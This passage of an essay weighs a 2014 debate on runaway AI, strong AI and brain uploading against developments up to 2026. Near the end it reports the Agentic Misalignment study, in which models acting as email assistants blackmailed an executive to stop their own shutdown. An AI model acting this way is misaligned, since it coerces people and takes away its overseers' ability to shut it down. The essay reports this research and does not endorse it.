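The unevenness probably has to do with how companies train the models. Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America notes that the method is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a new research direction. Such models could speed up research considerably while people still chose its direction.

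Observers disagreed about what METR's assessment implied about runaway AI progress. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz emphasised that METR had seen no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns. He wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Davidson thought the assessment was strong evidence that AI would soon do all AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would keep accelerating afterwards.

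He broke the loop into three steps. Better models supply more research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research produces better models. The first step had proved much stronger than he expected. In the second, labour had roughly doubled the pace of progress without a matching acceleration in computing. He thought this ruled out the view that scarce computing would block the loop from the start, though scarcity could still block it later. The third step, which is closest to Naam's *k*, had proved only a little stronger than he expected.

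That distinction limits what we can learn from 2026 about Naam's argument. Some of the acceleration came from models taking over people's work, and a company can hand over each task only once. Naam's calculation begins after the handover, when an AI designs its successor alone. Progress at Anthropic sped up in a year when his example, applied too early, would have implied shrinking gains. But *k* could still turn out to be above 1 once the models do all the work. Even if it is, Davidson expects full automation to make progress two or three times as fast.

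### Naam's view in 2026

Naam still does not expect runaway self-improvement in AI. He made the case in a short 2026 talk at a Foresight Institute gathering in Puerto Rico, *Contrarian Views on the State of AI*, and at greater length that March at the Abundance 360 conference. In a written introduction to the Foresight talk, *Common AI Narratives are Wrong*, he described "a gradient of increasing difficulty" that cleverer and better-funded efforts keep overcoming. He saw "no obvious wall" ahead, but thought superintelligence would need new algorithms because more computing power alone was unlikely to produce it.

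Naam now argues that difficulty rises more steeply than in his N^2 example. In the outline of the March talk, *Two Hours of AI Optimism*, he wrote that intelligence grows roughly as the logarithm of computing power, so steady gains require exponentially more computing power. He applied this to initial training, later reinforcement learning and the time a model spends reasoning about a question. He also thought the supply of human-written text was nearly exhausted. A runaway would require each round of improvement to yield more intelligence than went into it, and he saw no evidence of that.

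The logarithm describes the gains a company gets from adding computing to a given method. AI could also improve itself by finding better methods, which is where Naam expected the breakthroughs to come from. The growth rate also depends on how capability is measured. The same outline has AI capability doubling about every seven months and training computing tripling every 18 months, so capability grows about sixfold while computing grows threefold, which is much faster than logarithmic growth. Both descriptions can be right, because a benchmark score can rise in a straight line while the length of the tasks that a model can complete grows exponentially. For a feedback loop, the relevant measure is the ability to do more AI research, and a logarithmic law for test scores doesn't determine how that ability grows.

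Naam also wrote that no AI company had shown that its lead "can be translated into faster progress". That fairly described the public evidence in March 2026. By November, METR had estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed and that Anthropic's use of AI was probably the main cause.

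## The forecasts about who would build strong AI, and about uploading

Naam's argument about difficulty applies only after somebody has built an AI as capable as a person. He thought building one would take a long time because nobody knew how, nobody had much reason to try, and the ethical problems would slow down anyone who tried. Hertling answered all three points in February 2014.

### A method without a theory

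Naam called only one approach to strong AI promising, that of his friend Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, and he wanted to see it work first. Hertling admitted that nobody was sure how to build strong AI, but he compared the field to aviation. People studied and flew gliders for nearly a hundred years before the Wright brothers, and flight then advanced quickly because somebody added an engine. He also pointed out that evolution had produced sentience without any theory of how to do it.

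Progress in AI came from training large neural networks, which Naam's essay does not discuss. A neural network is a program made of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. During training, the computer repeatedly compares the network's output with the right answer and adjusts the connections slightly to reduce the error. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, used such a network to win ImageNet, a contest in recognising objects in photographs. The network's top five guesses missed the right label for about 15% of the pictures, compared with 26% for the runner-up.

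That network could only label pictures. General ability came later, when researchers trained much larger networks to predict the next word in huge amounts of text. People write about law, cooking, programming and almost everything else, so a network that predicts their words well has to pick up some competence in all of it. Companies then trained the networks further to follow instructions and solve problems.

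Hertling was closer to this than Naam was. In his example about testing time, he assumed an AI made of "neural networks and other similar algorithms" trained on large pools of data, though he did not present this as a forecast.

Naam was right that there was no theory, and there still isn't one. Researchers can't fully explain how a trained network reasons, and they have no agreed account of what makes anything sentient. But he was wrong to think that companies would need a theory before they could build something with general abilities. Training, like evolution, improves a system based on its results, so the people running it don't have to understand what it produces.

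### Who had a reason to build it

Naam wrote in the updated essay's opening summary that "very little strong AI work is happening" because the incentives are missing. Google had bought DeepMind, a London company whose founders openly wanted to build general AI, weeks before the original essay appeared, reportedly for at least £400 million. OpenAI started in December 2015 with the same goal, and several of its staff left to found Anthropic in 2021.

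By late 2026 the sums were far larger. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in November, which the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) describes as the largest stock market listing on record. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) puts OpenAI's revenue at about $50 billion a year. Naam may have been right that few people were working on strong AI in 2014, but he was wrong about why, and the money arrived within a decade.

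Hertling reached the right conclusion with some poor evidence. He cited James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* for the claim that billions of dollars were going into general AI, and named the American BRAIN project and Europe's Human Brain Project, which were both neuroscience programmes. The European one grew out of Blue Brain, a simulation project that Scientific American's *$1.3B 'Brain in a Box' Project Faces Skepticism* describes as an experiment in "integrative neuroscience". Hertling also reported that more than half of a conference audience wanted Data, the android in *Star Trek*, as a friend. His better argument was that useful machines need something like opinions. An automated customer service agent has to please the customer and control costs, so it needs goals and some flexibility in how it meets them.

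Dvorsky predicted in the io9 debate that AI was about to become a multi-billion-dollar industry in which competition would produce increasingly powerful algorithms. That was the most accurate of the three forecasts.

General AI is valuable because a company can train one model to write software, answer legal questions and summarise medical papers, then sell it to customers in all those fields. This is true even though hardly anyone would want Naam's example of a self-driving car with opinions of its own. A commenter on SelfAwarePatterns' *Are we headed for a Singularity?* (2014) agreed with Naam, asking what the point would be, since the world already had human-equivalent intelligences, and "they are called humans". But humans are expensive to employ, and a company can't copy them as it can a model.

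### Ethics as a brake

Naam asked whether switching off a sentient AI would be murder, whether its makers could experiment on it, and whether it would deserve privacy or a vote. Hertling replied that ethical problems had not stopped people from making nuclear bombs, biological weapons or the internal combustion engine. This doesn't quite answer Naam, who had predicted a delay rather than a halt. Biological weapons are also a poor example, since most countries have joined a 1972 treaty that bans them.

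Some companies did take up the question. Anthropic began a research programme on "model welfare" in April 2025, and that August it let two of its Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users. In November 2025 it promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained network) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Withdrawing one of these models therefore no longer means destroying it, which partly answers Naam's question about murder. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, took the opposite position in August 2025, arguing that companies should avoid building AI that even seems conscious.

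None of Anthropic's measures required it to stop an experiment or hold back a model. METR estimated that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed by late 2026, so concern for AI welfare can evidently coexist with very fast development. Naam's forecast applied only if the AI "truly is sentient", and nobody has shown that any AI is. Proof of sentience might still cause the trouble he expected. But he also doubted that investors would want to deal with such issues, and they have put enormous sums into systems whose sentience is an open question.

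### From general intelligence to sentience

All three obstacles depend on treating general intelligence and sentience as one thing. Naam wrote of "sentient, self-aware, self-motivated" digital intelligences with human-level reasoning, as if these qualities had to arrive together. His objections concern sentient machines, and even if they are all right, they need not make it harder to build a machine that reasons as well as a person.

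The essay itself contains a good argument against treating general reasoning and sentience as the same thing. Naam noted that people once thought a system would need to be sentient to play chess, prove theorems, answer phone calls or recognise speech, and it didn't. General reasoning may not require sentience either. If so, the obstacles he described apply only to sentient AI, which companies never needed to build.

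His forecast about products did much better. He expected demand for an AI secretary that could take complex instructions, carry them out and deal with other people on its owner's behalf, and he thought it could be "all artifice", with no real feelings. Today's assistants fit the first part of this description well, and AI agents go further by working for hours on a software project with little supervision. Naam expected such tools to arrive in place of strong AI, but in coding and mathematics, at least, they now have much of the reasoning ability he thought only strong AI would have.

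The second part, that the assistant is all artifice, is disputed. A language model can describe feelings fluently, but it learned to do so from text by people who have feelings, so its descriptions are weak evidence either way. Butlin, Long and colleagues therefore looked at how systems work in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They drew up a list of properties that scientific theories associate with consciousness, such as a "global workspace" that makes information available to all parts of a system. They judged that no AI of that time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but they saw no obvious technical barrier to building one. Other researchers, including the neuroscientist Anil Seth, suspect that consciousness depends on being alive.

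Naam can't easily agree with Seth, because Naam thinks minds can run on matter other than brains. On his view, whether an AI assistant is sentient depends on the kind of activity inside it, and there is no accepted test for that.

### Danger without sentience

Dvorsky thought the threat would come from narrow but powerful AI, and told Naam that sentience and human-like reasoning were irrelevant to it. He imagined a large population of expert systems working too fast for people to follow. Some might copy or improve themselves and compete for resources, and a poorly programmed one could do great harm without feeling anything. His example of what might come was Stuxnet, the American and Israeli computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges.

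Naam agreed that the risks would grow, but he thought the world was already living with them in the form of spam, malware, high-frequency trading and corporations, and had developed defences such as filters and firewalls. He argued that the same technology often helps both attackers and defenders. Cheap gene sequencing might help a terrorist design a virus, but it also helps doctors identify a new one in the field. His claim that high-frequency trading "seems to be dying" was wrong. He was right that armies would want autonomous drones because radio links to human pilots are easy to jam. Russia and Ukraine have since both used drones that can steer themselves to a target after losing the signal.

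SelfAwarePatterns' author offered a reassurance common in 2014, that AIs would not care about their own survival "until we program them to". Lynch and colleagues (2025), in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, tested sixteen models from several companies as email assistants in fictional businesses. In one scenario, the model read that an executive who was having an affair planned to shut it down. Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. The researchers had built the scenario to leave few other options, so the test doesn't show how often this would happen in real use. But nobody had programmed the models to protect themselves, and the threat would be just as serious whether or not they felt anything, so Dvorsky's argument was the stronger one.

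### Computers big enough for a brain

Naam also considered creating a digital mind by copying a brain. He started from a simulation roughly the size of a cat's brain, with 1.6 billion neurons and almost 9 trillion synapses (the junctions where neurons pass signals). It ran about 600 times slower than real time. He assumed computers were getting 100 times faster every ten years and concluded that one able to run a human brain in real time should be on sale by 2035 to 2040.

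The estimate follows from his figures, with some margin. A human brain has about 11 times as many synapses as the simulation, or about 60 times as many neurons if the total is a hundred billion, as he assumed. Simulating a human brain in real time would therefore take between 7,000 and 38,000 times as much computing power. At the growth rate he used, that would be available 19 to 23 years after the 2009 simulation, between 2028 and 2032. Hertling read the estimate as agreement that destructive uploads would be feasible around 2040, but Naam had given a date only for the computer.

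Naam also wrongly credited the cat-scale simulation to Blue Brain. IBM began Blue Brain in 2005 with Henry Markram's institution, the EPFL in Lausanne, as Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* recounts. Dharmendra Modha then started a competing project at IBM's Almaden Research Center, and the cat-scale simulation was his. Berkeley Lab's *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner* calls it C2. Modha announced that it ran on a machine with 147,456 processors, the same number that Naam gives. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009), Markram called Modha's paper a hoax and objected that its neurons were far too simple, which is also one of Naam's complaints.

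Computer simulations have already matched the human brain in number of neurons. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, describe a simulation of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 11.2 million processor cores of a Chinese supercomputer. They don't say how its speed compares with a real brain's, so Naam's real-time target may still be some way off. Naam extrapolated from raw speed, but Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, say the main hardware limits on simulating mammal brains are now memory and the links between processors.

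The simulation also doesn't reproduce any particular person's brain. Feng and colleagues used MRI scans to estimate how many neurons each small region holds and how likely any two regions are to be connected. The software then drew the individual synapses at random from those probabilities. Their strengths never change, so the simulated brain can't learn. More realistic neurons require far more computing power. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes a simulation of a mouse's cortex on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. Its cells are much more detailed, but there are only 9 million of them, with 26 billion synapses.

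### Scanning a brain and getting it right

Uploading a particular person would require mapping that person's synapses. Naam saw no prospect of doing this from outside the skull within a century, because the best scanners blurred about 10,000 neurons together. The method that worked was to preserve a brain in plastic, cut it into slices 30 nanometres thick and photograph each one with an electron microscope, a process "guaranteed to be fatal".

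Mapping synapses still means cutting up a dead brain. The largest complete wiring diagram so far is of a male fruit fly, with 166,700 neurons. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) reports that it took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, even with AI doing part of the tracing. For larger animals, researchers have mapped only samples of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. A similar piece of human cortex, about a millionth of the brain, has some 16,000 identified cells, and people have fully checked 104 of them.

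The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and storing the images would take at least 2 zettabytes, or two billion terabytes. Better software should bring the cost down, but human neurons are larger and harder to trace.

Naam was right that such a map would be enough to draw a specific person's wiring diagram, but the diagram leaves out much of what determines how strongly one neuron affects another, because electron microscopes reveal little about the molecules involved. Researchers can measure some of this by recording living neurons, but they have never recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. In mice the limit is about a million neurons, or 1% of the brain. Researchers cannot yet work out a neuron's behaviour from its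 structure alone.

A Stanford project announced in November 2026 will instead train a "digital twin" of the human brain on data that scientists plan to collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether it is useful or feasible. Even if the model accurately predicts what a brain does, it might not work the way a brain does, in which case Zanichelli and colleagues would call it a simulation rather than an emulation.

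Naam's main doubt was how much biological detail a copy needs. The simulated neurons he knew of had no receptors for drugs to act on, so he asked whether an uploaded mind could take an antidepressant or get drunk. The simulations also left out glial cells, which support neurons and appear to play a part in thinking, and the electric fields through which neurons can affect neighbours they have no synapses with. He accepted that all of these details might prove unimportant. Zanichelli and colleagues still list which details matter as an unresolved question.

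The nearest thing to an upload so far is a simulated fly. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a brain model with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections, based on a real fly's wiring. The model controls a virtual body with 87 joints, which walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae and then eats. Much of this behaviour comes from outside the brain model, though. To move the legs, the company slightly modified existing software that imitates how a fly walks, and chose by hand how the activity of a few neurons would steer that software. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons carrying commands from brain to body. The model's visual neurons respond to the scene but have little effect on what the fly does. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing, so the virtual fly heads for the food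 whether or not it has just eaten.
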